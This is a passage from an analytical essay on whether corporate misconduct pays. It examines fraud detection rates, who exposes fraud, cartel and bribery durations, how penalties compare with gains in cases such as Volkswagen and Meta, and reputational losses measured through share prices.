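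The main estimates also suffer from small numbers of cases. The figure of 0.29 depends on seven cases at Andersen's former clients, and it doubles to 0.59 without communications and transport companies. The result for corrected accounts is much more stable, staying between 0.30 and 0.40 in every such test. Another weakness is that the headline result applies a detection likelihood for bad accounting to every kind of securities fraud. Using the ratio for securities fraud itself, 0.47, lowers the estimated share of companies committing fraud from 10 percent to 7 percent, the safer lower bound.

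The experiment also stops at the end of 2003, when about two thirds of these frauds were still hidden, so it doesn't show how many stayed hidden for good. If Andersen's collapse had only brought discoveries forward, discoveries at the other companies should have caught up over the next few years, and there is no clear sign that they did. A short delay is therefore unlikely, but a fraud that surfaced in 2012 would still count as undetected.

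Even so, the one-third estimate may be too high. Dyck and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Zakolyukina in which only 6 percent of manipulated accounts are detected.

### Who finds out

Fraud against investors has professional hunters, which most concealed harm does not. Yet the official watchdogs find little of it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, an article published the following year, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each to work out who had first brought it to light. Managers or boards had revealed 64 of the frauds themselves. These are the shares for the other 152:

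| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% |
| Media | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 6.6% |
| Everyone else, including law firms | 11.2% |

The media's share rises to 24 percent when cases with larger fines and settlements are given more weight, probably because journalists gain little from exposing minor irregularities at obscure companies.

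Law firms exposed only 3 percent of the cases. Lawsuits usually begin after someone else has found the harm, and customers can't punish a firm for harm they haven't heard about. If no employee reports the harm and no journalist investigates, the firm can escape every form of punishment.

Employees often know the most, and they have good reasons to keep quiet. Among the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

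Financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. American law gives people who report fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, and the successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Such claims are especially common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent in other industries. But the reward depends on the government having lost money, so it offers little to a claims reviewer who sees an insurer refusing its private customers' valid claims.

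### How long the exposed cases ran

Misstated accounts have some of the shortest detection lags. Dyck and colleagues count 122 accounting cases that the SEC pursued at large American companies between 1998 and 2005. These cases cover 369 years of misconduct, or about three years each. The 241 securities frauds that led to shareholder lawsuits in the same period lasted just under two years on average.

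Both averages are rough and probably too low. This count seems to leave out any years of fraud before 1998, and a shareholder lawsuit covers only the period that the court certifies. Some accounting frauds last far longer. The Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for twenty years behind bad acquisitions and accounting tricks.

Cartels, which are secret agreements among competitors to keep prices high, tend to last longer. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, report that most studies put the average life of a discovered cartel at five to seven years. Three of the samples they cite give the chance that a cartel ends in any one year:

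- 13 to 17 percent for 184 American convictions from 1961 to 1988, which implies an average life of six to eight years
- about 13 percent for 86 European Commission convictions from 1969 to 2007, or nearly eight years
- 24 percent for more than 200 cartels in developing countries from 1995 to 2013, or about four years

These durations approximate the detection lag but tend to understate it. The official starting date is either the earliest date for which investigators have evidence or one that the companies negotiated with them, so the cartel may have started earlier. The durations also exclude any time between the cartel's end and its discovery.

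For foreign bribery, the best figures measure the time from the last criminal act to the penalty. The OECD's *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014) covers 427 penalties against people and companies between 1999 and mid-2014. Dates were available for 374 of them. The average delay rose from 2.0 years in 1999, when there was a single case, to 7.3 years in 2013, when there were 42. The longest delay was 15 years.

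This measure combines the sanction lag with any part of the detection lag that remained after the last bribe, so the sanction lag alone must be shorter. But the whole delay, from the first bribe to the penalty, must be longer, because the measure leaves out the years when the company was winning contracts with bribes. If a bribery scheme ran for three years and then took the 2013 average to reach a penalty, the company would have had an advantage over its honest rivals for ten years.

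### Why the measured lags mislead

The cartel figures do not measure the chance of getting caught, though economists and lawyers have often read them that way. Studies of the right level for fines have assumed that the authorities have a 15 percent chance of catching a cartel each year. A group of economists and professors told an American appeals court in 2014 that, by some estimates, more than two thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Harrington and Wei show that the data support neither claim, and Harrington admits he made the first mistake himself.

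Their reasoning is simple. A cartel can end because the authorities discover it or because its members fall out. Let q be the yearly chance of discovery and k the yearly chance of collapse. If every cartel faces the same chances, the average life of a cartel in years is

1 / (k + q − kq)

If the authorities are also as likely to discover a cartel that has just collapsed as an active one, the share of cartels they ever discover is

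q / (k + q − kq)

A short average lag is no evidence that most cases come to light. If q is 14 percent and k is 1.2 percent in one country, the authorities eventually discover 93 percent of cartels there. If q is 1 percent and k is 14.1 percent in another, they discover 7 percent. The average cartel lasts 6.7 years in both countries, and a researcher who saw only the discovered ones would find no difference in how long they lasted.

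The average duration of discovered cartels may still be roughly right for all cartels. The discovered ones would be a fair sample if every cartel were equally likely to collapse and equally likely to be detected. These chances differ, which creates two errors in opposite directions. Unstable cartels often collapse before anyone finds them, so the sample contains too many long-lived ones. Easily detected cartels have shorter lives and enter the sample more often, so it contains too few of the well-hidden, longer-lived ones. In most of Harrington and Wei's simulations, the net error is below 20 percent.

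That result is less reassuring for a new kind of misconduct. Harrington and Wei assume that cartels have always formed at a steady rate, so very old ones have had time to be discovered. But if a harmful practice spread through an industry in 2000, and half of the cases were discovered after two years and the other half after twenty, a study in 2010 would report an average detection lag of two years, when the true average is eleven. A survey of corporate pollution in 1995 would likewise have missed DuPont, whose plant had by then been releasing PFOA for 44 years.

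This problem probably affects the bribery figures. Many countries outlawed foreign bribery only around 1999, when the OECD's convention against it took effect, so their first cases could not be very old. Part of the rise from 2.0 to 7.3 years may reflect the age of the laws. The OECD suggests other explanations, including appeals, more sophisticated schemes and a growing reluctance to settle. It also notes that its data exclude cases that authorities closed because the legal time limit had run out. Those cases may include some of the longest delays.

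Sanction lags can be measured only for cases that end in a penalty. By the end of 2024, 16 of the 46 countries in the Anti-Bribery Convention had not reported any penalty for foreign bribery, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026). It is hard to believe that no company from any of these countries paid a bribe in 25 years.

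The United States was opening fewer foreign bribery cases even before its policy changed in 2025. Companies disclosed only four new federal investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in 2024, the fewest in ten years and down from 32 in 2016, according to the *2024 FCPA Year in Review* from Stanford's FCPA Clearinghouse. In 2025 the White House ordered a pause in criminal enforcement that lasted four months, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026). The Justice Department also dropped about half of its open FCPA investigations after a review, according to another law firm, Paul, Weiss. Some of the companies it stopped investigating may have done nothing wrong. If others did, their cases will be missing from any future average, which might even fall if prosecutors kept the cases they could finish quickly.

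### Months or decades

Some harm surfaces quickly because the victims can see what happened and who did it, as in a car crash. But a customer who overpays a cartel may not know what the price would have been otherwise. Harrington and Wei expect industrial buyers to notice overcharging more often than retail shoppers. A patient who sees only her own refused insurance claim is more like the retail shopper.

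When victims can't see the pattern, exposure often depends on someone new reading the records, as happened with Andersen's former clients. Something similar happens when one company buys another. Companies reported themselves in 137 of the bribery cases in the OECD's 2014 data. Of these cases, 28 percent came to light when a buyer examined a company before or during a merger, almost as many as through internal audits, and 17 percent came to light through whistleblowers. A firm that keeps the same auditor, managers and owners for decades may never face such an examination.

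People also need a reason to look for concealed harm. Dyck and colleagues repeated their experiment on companies with assets below $750 million and found a detection likelihood of 0.29 for securities fraud, against 0.47 at large companies. They think this is mainly because small companies often have too little money to make a lawsuit worth a lawyer's time. The same weak incentive to sue should protect a large company whose practice costs each victim very little, unless the victims can sue together.

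Sometimes harm stays hidden even though the evidence is public, because nobody knows what to look for. Until 2005, outsiders did not understand that companies were backdating stock options, which means pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. Dyck and colleagues cite a later study of grants from 1996 to 2005, which found that chief executives or directors at 12 percent of listed companies had received options on the day of the month when the price was lowest. Some of this was luck, but once researchers knew the pattern, they could search a decade of records for it. How long the backdating stayed hidden therefore depended on when someone thought of the test.

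Harm may stay hidden even after someone correctly warns a regulator about it. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous Ponzi scheme, and failed to act on them.

Finally, some deceptions become harder to maintain over time. A company that invents profits must eventually explain why it doesn't have the cash, and each year of invented profits makes the gap larger. This may be why false accounts tend to surface within a few years. But an insurer that wrongly refuses claims has real profits and the cash to match, so an auditor could check every figure in its accounts without finding anything wrong.

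## Are fines and damages larger than the gains?

A company can profit from breaking the rules even after paying every fine and settlement it owes. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to compare the penalty with the gain in each case. Penalties are mostly public, but companies rarely reveal what they gained. Cartels are the best place to start because a cartel's gain is close to the extra money its customers paid.

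### Cartels

*Does Crime Pay?* (Connor and Lande, 2019) compares penalties with gains for 75 cartels punished in the United States. It measures each cartel's gains by the overcharge, the amount customers paid above the competitive price. The penalties are the total of fines on companies and executives, payouts to customers who sued, and prison time, valued at $6 million per year.

Following Becker, Connor and Lande wanted penalties large enough to make up for the cartels that escape. They assumed that a cartel has a 25 to 30 percent chance of being discovered and convicted, and divided the overcharge by that chance to get the required penalty. Actual penalties came to 9 to 12 percent of the required amount based on median overcharges, and 16 to 21 percent based on means. Only two of the 75 cartels paid roughly the required amount or more.

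Most of the shortfall in these percentages comes from dividing the overcharge by the chance of being caught, so they don't show whether a convicted cartel made a profit. If a penalty is 12 percent of what deterrence requires, and the chance of being caught is 30 percent, the penalty is 40 percent of the overcharge. The same calculation puts the full range at roughly 36 to 70 percent of the overcharge, so even the cartels that lost in court kept between a third and two thirds of it.

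Other figures are consistent with this. In 71 American cases, the median settlement with customers was 37 percent of their losses and the mean was 65 percent, although American law entitles them to three times their losses. As far as Connor and Lande know, customers also never received interest for the years before judgment.

The share of the overcharge that cartels paid back is more reliable evidence than the headline figure, because calculating it does not require a guess about undiscovered cartels. It still requires an estimate of how much cartels overcharge, which economists disagree about.

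The median overcharge in Connor's database is 23 percent. Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*, reanalyzed 1,119 cartels from an earlier version of the database. The estimates ranged from zero to 1,800 percent and came from court rulings, newspapers, books and academic studies that used very different methods. Some compared prices during the cartel with prices before or after it, and so attributed every price change to the cartel. Boyer and Kotchoni used the more reliable estimates to correct the rest, and got a mean of 15.5 percent and a median of 16 percent.

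If the overcharge estimates for the 75 cartels are too high by the same proportion as those in the whole database, the result depends on whether we use the median or the mean. The median overcharge falls by less than a third, which raises penalties to a little over half of the overcharge, so the typical convicted cartel still made money. The mean falls by two thirds, because a few enormous estimates had inflated it, and this raises penalties to about twice the overcharge. Neither figure is reliable, because the 75 cartels may not share the errors of the whole database. Most convicted cartels probably still profit.

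A study of European cartels reached a more favorable verdict on fines. Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2013), in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?*, pointed out that a company does not decide once and for all to join a cartel. Each year it can stay or leave, so it compares one more year of extra profit with the risk of a fine in that year. A fine F is then large enough to deter if

F ≥ Δπ / α

where Δπ is the company's extra profit from one year in the cartel and α is the chance that the authorities discover the cartel in that year. By this test, the fines that the European Commission imposed between 2005 and 2010 were on average above the level needed to deter, though they varied widely. In the abstract of the article they published later, Allain and colleagues said only that the fines were sufficient "in a significant number of cases".

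The formula is sensible, but the answer depends heavily on α, the yearly chance of discovery. The fine must equal about seven years of extra profit if α is 15 percent, and a hundred years if it is 1 percent. European law also caps fines at 10 percent of a company's total annual sales. Fines in four of the thirteen largest recent cases had reached that cap.

### Drug companies

Arnold, Stewart and Beck (2020) added up the penalties that large drug companies paid over 13 years for illegal conduct, mostly overpricing, paying kickbacks and promoting drugs for unapproved uses. The penalties totaled more than $33 billion, of which GlaxoSmithKline paid nearly $10 billion, according to UNC Charlotte's *Research shows price pharmaceutical firms pay for illegal practices*. About 85 percent of the companies had paid penalties, and most had broken the law for at least four years.

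Critics often call such penalties a cost of doing business. Arnold replied that this is true only for someone who regards breaking the law as a legitimate strategy, and cited his other research linking illegal activity to less innovation. He also noted that four companies had paid no penalties, which he took as evidence that a large drug company can do without misconduct. But a company without penalties may not have been caught. His reply also leaves open whether the penalties exceed the gains, because the study covers what companies paid, not what they gained. *Harmful Marketing* points out that nobody can know what penalty would deter misconduct without knowing the profit from a product.

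Liu, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturer Kickback Resolutions and Associated Financial Penalties, 2000-2025*, came closer to comparing penalties with gains. They collected 64 cases in which the US government accused a drug company of paying doctors or others to favor its drugs, then looked up each drug's US sales during the years of the alleged kickbacks. In the 46 cases with complete data, penalties totaled $10.25 billion, or 2.2 percent of the $458.6 billion in sales, according to HealthLeaders.

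That figure is easy to misread because doctors would have prescribed most of these drugs anyway. The gain from kickbacks was only the profit on the additional prescriptions. If a company keeps 80 cents of every extra dollar of sales, kickbacks that raised sales by 3 percent would have covered the penalty, before counting the cost of the kickbacks. It is hard to believe that companies would pay doctors for years for a smaller increase, but the study did not measure the effect on sales.

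Penalties can be much heavier when a drug injures people. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* covers products whose severe side effects became known between 1997 and 2019. After American regulators held public meetings about eleven drugs and one device, their annual sales fell from $29.1 billion to $4.9 billion, a drop of 83 percent, though the article gives 94 percent. The manufacturers also paid $39.7 billion because of lawsuits. More than half of that went to 600,000 people over one diet drug combination, fenfluramine-phentermine.

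An injured patient can sue and show a jury a doctor's records, but a patient whose doctor took money to prescribe a slightly worse drug usually doesn't know it. Even a deadly drug can be profitable overall. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and *Harmful Marketing* cites an estimate that the company made at least $2 billion from it after all penalties and settlements.

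### Volkswagen

Volkswagen probably lost more than it gained by gaming emissions tests. From about 2008, it sold diesel cars with software that detected official tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. American regulators exposed it in September 2015, after university researchers had measured the exhaust of cars on the road.

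By 2020, Volkswagen put the cost of the scandal at €31.3 billion, including fines, buybacks, repairs and legal fees, or about €2,800 per car. Nobody outside the company knows how much it gained by cheating. If, for illustration, proper pollution controls had cost €300 more per car, cheating would have saved €3.3 billion, about a tenth of the bill. Cheating also kept some buyers who would have chosen another brand if the cars had been more expensive or less powerful. But to break even, Volkswagen would have needed to gain €2,800 per car, which is more than a mass-market carmaker usually earns on a whole car. Discounting the bill at 8 percent over eight years lowers that threshold to about €1,500, which is still high.

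Volkswagen's bill was large mainly because of the United States, where it agreed to pay up to about $25 billion after selling fewer than 600,000 of the affected cars. That leaves perhaps €9 billion for the other ten million or so, or less than €900 per car. If the United States had treated Volkswagen as other countries did, it is much less clear that cheating would have been a financial mistake.

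Even in this case, the penalty exceeds the gain only for a company that gets caught. With a gain of €3.3 billion and a bill of €31.3 billion, cheating loses money on average only if the chance of getting caught is above about 11 percent. With a gain of €10 billion, that threshold would be 32 percent, close to the share of fraud at large American companies that Dyck and colleagues think comes to light.

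### What Meta expected to pay for scam ads

No document shows that DuPont's managers weighed the profit from polluting against the likely penalty. Documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, do show managers making this kind of comparison.

Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described in November 2025. Meta's staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion clearly suspicious scam ads a day.

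According to one of the documents, from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a celebrity or well-known brand. The same document said this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Another document described fines as certain and estimated them at up to $1 billion.

With these figures, the company would earn back the largest expected fine in less than eight weeks. The break-even probability of being penalized would be above 100 percent, so even a certain and immediate fine of that size would not deter the company.

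However, revenue overstates the gain. Advertisers bid for space on Meta's platforms in an auction, so when the company removes a scam ad, another advertiser's ad takes its place, usually at a slightly lower price. If honest advertisers had replaced 80 percent of the lost revenue, the scam ads would have been worth $1.4 billion a year instead of $7 billion, which is still more than a single fine of $1 billion.

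Meta's decisions suggest that it expected acting against fraudulent advertisers to be expensive. In early 2025 the team that checked suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million over six months. The company banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95 percent sure of fraud, and charged suspected advertisers higher prices when it was less sure. A team that Meta set up to tackle banned ads from China cut their share of its Chinese revenue from 19 to 9 percent in half a year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent.

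Meta disputes much of this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view" and that the 10 percent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate ads. Meta later arrived at a lower number, but Stone declined to give it. He said the 0.15 percent was a projection, not a hard limit, that the Chinese team was always meant to be temporary, and that Meta does not wait for regulators to force it to act. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58 percent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025.

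The objection to the 10 percent figure is fair, since the total also covers illegal gambling and other banned goods. It applies less to the $3.5 billion, which covers only the riskier scam ads. The drop in user reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who get no response may stop reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about scam messages.

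The documents also give some evidence that the threat of penalties deters. Meta planned to cut the share of revenue from banned ads from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 5.8 percent in 2027, starting in countries where it feared regulators would soon act. So the threat influenced the company, but mostly where it was immediate.

### The cases about children

The large penalties Meta faced in 2026 were for other conduct, so they can't be weighed against its revenue from scam ads. Several concern harm to young people. In Los Angeles, a jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had sued Meta and YouTube over the effects of their apps on her. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $6 million every 16 minutes. One verdict of this size is therefore negligible for Meta, though thousands of them would be significant.

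New Mexico accused Meta of misleading parents about the safety of its platforms and of endangering children. A jury heard the first part of the case in February and March 2026, and a judge heard the second in May, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The jury found 75,000 violations, the New Mexico Department of Justice reports. State law allows up to $5,000 for each willful violation, and the jury imposed the maximum, $375 million. The state's lawyer had asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*.

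On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to put another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would appeal. Attorney General Raúl Torrez said the $3.7 billion the state had presented in court was its estimate of the total harm to New Mexico's children (KUNM, *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers*, 2026). Even if the $942 million that the jury and judge imposed survives the appeal, it is about a quarter of that estimate.

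The largest settlement came three weeks later, in August 2026, when Meta settled with 47 states a week into a trial in California. Newspapers had reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, and 29 states had sued in 2023. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta will pay over ten years. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the agreement with the 29 states, worth up to $17.1 billion, on the day the states announced it.

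Meta must pay about $12 billion of the full amount in any case. It owes the other $5.3 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety measures and together pay the same sum. Paid in ten equal yearly installments and discounted at 8 percent, the $12 billion is worth about $8 billion today, or 4 percent of one year's revenue. Meta will pay the last installment about fifteen years after the newspaper reports.

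The condition about rivals makes sense if the selection argument is right. Meta agreed to daily time limits for children and to stop notifications during school hours, but teenagers who reach the limit on Instagram may just move to TikTok. A penalty that also binds competitors would remove their advantage. But if they refuse, Meta's penalty shrinks and they pay nothing under this agreement.

The states that settled got much less per resident than New Mexico won in court. California expects at least $1.5 billion, or about $38 per resident, while New Mexico won $942 million, or about $450 per resident. The settling states avoided the risk of losing and secured safety measures and an independent auditor nationwide, and New Mexico could still lose much of its award on appeal. Even so, a company that settles most cases and loses a few will pay much less than you would expect from the headline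 verdicts.

The states say that Meta designed its apps to hook children. To compare the settlement with Meta's gain from the features at issue, one would have to know how much time young people would have spent on the apps without them, how much advertising they would then have seen, and what the features were worth later, when those teenagers became adult users. Meta may have some of this information from its own experiments. Outsiders have only total revenue, which is almost no help in estimating the gain from particular features.

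If Meta earned an extra $560 million from the features in each of the past ten years and invested the money at 8 percent, it would now have about $8 billion, enough to cover the settlement's guaranteed payments. That annual gain is less than 0.3 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. If the features earned more than $560 million a year, the company is still ahead when only the settlement is counted.

This calculation omits two costs. The time limits and other restrictions will reduce Meta's future revenue, perhaps by more than the cash payments, and Meta still faces other lawsuits. Lawyers told The Information, in *Meta's Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms*, that the agreement probably won't help Meta in its other cases about harm to young users. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties in the California trial could reach $1.4 trillion, but legal experts thought this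 unlikely or impossible. The figure reflects how the law multiplies violations more than what a court would have ordered.

### Twenty-five billion dollars for one state

On October 21, 2026, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a separate privacy case. The award is believed to be the largest commercial verdict in American history in nominal dollars, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Meta's $25B Data Privacy Trial Loss*.

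New Mexico's case goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that used a personality quiz to obtain data from about 87 million Facebook profiles and used the data to target ads in the 2016 American election. The scandal became widely known in 2018, and Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay the federal government $5 billion over privacy violations. New Mexico's case also covered Facebook's statements about misinformation and hate speech. According to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026), the case concerned 26 public statements made between 2010 and 2021.

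The jury found nearly 43.9 million willful violations. New Mexico has only about 2.1 million people, but the jury accepted that a misleading statement could deceive all of them, including those who did not use Facebook, and counted violations on that basis. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219.5 billion, more than Meta's revenue in 2025. The judge reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

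The size of the penalty therefore has little to do with harm or gain. Meta's lawyer objected that the jury had not found that "any New Mexican heard or saw these statements", according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Meta had argued that the penalty should be at most $3.4 billion and that ten times that amount would be unconstitutional. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion.

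In August 2026, 48 of the other states signed an $18 billion settlement that also released Meta from future liability over Cambridge Analytica, ABC News reports. This appears to be the agreement over young users, which Meta valued at $18 billion, apparently with Texas included. The settlement averages $375 million per state, and New Mexico's award in the privacy case alone is about 67 times that. An executive predicting the penalty for misleading statements about privacy would have had to guess whether any state would refuse to settle and how a jury would count violations.

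| Case | Amount | Share of Meta's 2025 revenue | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, one plaintiff | $6 million, including YouTube's share | 0.003% | Jury verdict |
| New Mexico, child safety | $942 million | 0.5% | Meta said it would appeal |
| 47 states, harm to young users | About $12 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years | 6% to 8.5% | Judge approved the agreement with 29 states |
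| New Mexico, privacy | $25 billion | 12% | Meta expects to win on appeal |

New Mexico's lawyers argued that Meta would change only if the penalty was large enough to affect its share price. After the judge announced the $25 billion penalty, the shares were trading 2 percent higher, so by that test it had no visible effect that day. This doesn't prove that investors regard $25 billion as trivial, because they knew the state had asked for up to $40 billion, they may expect an appeals court to cut the award, and Meta was due to report its quarterly results that afternoon.

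The judgment carries 15 percent interest a year until Meta pays, or $3.75 billion for each year of an appeal. That rate is higher than most companies earn on their investments, so Meta would not profit from delaying a payment it eventually has to make. However, the interest starts only with the judgment. At a discount rate of 8 percent, $25 billion paid ten years after Cambridge Analytica used the data in 2016 is worth $11.6 billion in 2016.

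If the order stands, the award will almost certainly exceed what Facebook gained in New Mexico. The state has about 0.6 percent of the American population. Even if Meta had earned all of its 2025 revenue in the United States, New Mexico's share by population would have been roughly $1.2 billion, and the real figure is much lower. The award equals twenty years of revenue at that inflated level. Even the $3.4 billion maximum that Meta proposed would probably exceed the gain in the state.

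But Facebook made the same statements to the whole country, so the right comparison is between all the penalties for those statements and everything the company gained from them nationwide. Nobody has measured how many people would have left Facebook, or shared less, if it had described its data practices honestly. If the statements kept revenue 5 percent higher, the extra revenue over two and a half years at the 2025 level would be $25 billion. Facebook was much smaller for most of the period, and only part of that revenue would have been profit, so the order might well exceed the gain. The order could also be smaller than the gain if the statements helped the company keep users for many years afterward.

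A final judgment of $25 billion would show that an American court can impose a penalty that one of the world's richest companies can't dismiss as a routine expense. It would not show that such penalties are common, since 48 other states together settled for $18 billion, less than New Mexico won alone. It could not have deterred Facebook's executives in 2010, because they had no reason to expect it. Executives making similar decisions now would have to consider it, but they would also know that it took a state willing to go to trial alone and a jury that counted 43.9 million violations in a population of 2.1 million.

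## Does lost reputation punish what the law misses?

Courts and regulators may take years to set a penalty, but investors can sell a company's shares within minutes of bad news. Customers, lenders and employees can also leave without waiting for a verdict. If enough of them do, the company may be punished even if the fine is small, and Douglas Diamond could be right that corporate reputation and shareholder governance are enough.

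### Putting a price on lost trust

Economists estimate reputational loss from share prices, which reflect what investors expect a company to earn. When news of misconduct breaks, they compare the company's shares with the whole market that day and attribute the difference to the news. Part of the fall has nothing to do with trust. Investors expect the company to pay fines and damages, and if its accounts were false, they also learn that it was never worth the old price. Economists subtract these amounts and call the remainder reputational loss:

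reputational loss = fall in share value − fines − damages − correction of false accounts

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) illustrates the correction with a hypothetical company that has $100 of assets. Investors pay $1.50 for each dollar of assets, so the company is worth $150. Its managers then overstate the assets by $10, which raises its value to $165. When the truth comes out, the value drops back to $150 even if nobody trusts the company any less, so the correction is $15.

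Suppose the value actually falls to $105 and investors expect $5 in fines and damages. The total fall is $60. Subtracting the $15 correction and the $5 in penalties leaves a reputational loss of $40.

This method counts anything the researchers fail to subtract as lost reputation. For example, investors may have paid $1.50 per dollar of assets only because the false accounts made the company seem to be growing fast. If they now pay $1.20, the company's $100 of assets should have been valued at $120, not $150, and $30 of the supposed reputational loss is a further correction for the false accounts.

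### Companies that falsified their accounts

Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied all 585 cases of false accounting that the SEC and the Justice Department brought from 1978 to 2002. Regulators fined only 47 of the companies, and the median fine was $890,000. But the companies' share prices fell by an average of 25 percent on the day the first bad news came out.

For the 384 companies with enough data, Karpoff and colleagues added up the falls on that day and on every later announcement about the case:

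| Part of the fall in share value | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Shareholder lawsuits | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Correction of false accounts | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Reputational loss | 101.5 | 66.6% |
| Total | 152.5 | 100% |

Reputational loss was about 7.5 times the legal penalties. For each dollar a company had inflated its value by, it lost that dollar, plus 36 cents to legal penalties and $2.71 to reputational damage.

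Suppose a company could keep the whole of each inflated dollar, perhaps by selling new shares at the false price. If it faced only the 36 cents in legal penalties, it would profit even if punishment were certain. Adding the $2.71 in lost reputation lowers the break-even probability of punishment to 33 percent. Dyck and colleagues estimate that the same share of frauds come to light, so the company would roughly break even on average.

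Reputational loss also comes sooner than a fine. Shareholders lost a quarter of the company's value at the first announcement, while the whole enforcement process took more than four years on average. Reputational loss therefore largely removes the delay between detection and punishment, but it doesn't shorten the delay before detection.

Of the 384 companies, 190 failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended. Some were probably in trouble already, since a struggling company has more reason to falsify its accounts. But failing companies don't explain the main result, because the survivors lost even more reputation, $3.83 per inflated dollar.

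The study covers only companies that got caught, and the SEC doesn't report the investigations it drops, so the sample probably leaves out many of the milder cases. False accounts hurt investors, whose trading sets the share price, so other kinds of harm might produce a much weaker reaction.

### British firms and their fines

American cases come out in stages, so other news can distort the figures. Until about 2011, British financial regulators usually announced a case only after they had finished the investigation and set the penalty. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used this practice to measure the reaction to a single announcement.

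They began with 341 cases from 2001 to early 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies. They dropped those where the news had leaked, the compensation was unclear or something else could have moved the share price, which left 40. In 26 of them the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage policies. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, meaning people who do no business with it, for example through weak checks on money laundering or failures to report trades.

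| Average, as a share of the company's value | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

The gain in the last column is too small to distinguish from zero. Across all 40 cases, reputational loss averaged 1.41 percent of the company's value, about nine times the average fine of 0.15 percent. The ratio drops to about five if compensation counts as a penalty too.

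A company's shares might also fall because it has to give up a profitable practice, which would end the gain rather than punish the company. Armour and colleagues therefore compared misconduct that had clearly raised profits with misconduct that had not, and found no significant difference in the reputational loss. With only 26 cases, though, they could easily have missed a difference. When they put back most of the cases they had dropped, bringing the sample to 80, the fall in share value after wrongs against customers or investors was 1.32 percent, half as large as in the smaller sample.

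### Polluters

Fourteen cases is a small sample, but research on pollution supports the same conclusion. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' share prices fall, but by about the amount expected from the legal penalties alone.

The study covers 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Share values fell by 1.69 percent on average when a newspaper first reported an allegation. Where penalties were known, they averaged 2.26 percent of the company's value, more than the average fall in share value. When the researchers left out cases that became public only at settlement, reputational loss made up about a fifth of the fall, still too little to distinguish from zero. The fall depended on the size of the fine or damages,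 not on the type of harm.

Those violations happened before social media and most sustainable investing, which might have made investors less forgiving. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with newer data and again found no significant reputational loss on average. This makes it more reasonable to ignore reputational loss when calculating DuPont's break-even probability. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value, so polluters also had less to fear from the law.

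### Why the victim matters

The usual explanation is that people punish a company when they expect it to harm them next. A customer who learns that a bank sold unsuitable policies has a selfish reason to go elsewhere. A lender who learns that a borrower's accounts were false will charge more for the next loan. But a factory that buys chemicals gets the same product at the same price whether or not the supplier poisons a river. The people living by the river may be furious, but they don't buy from the supplier, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

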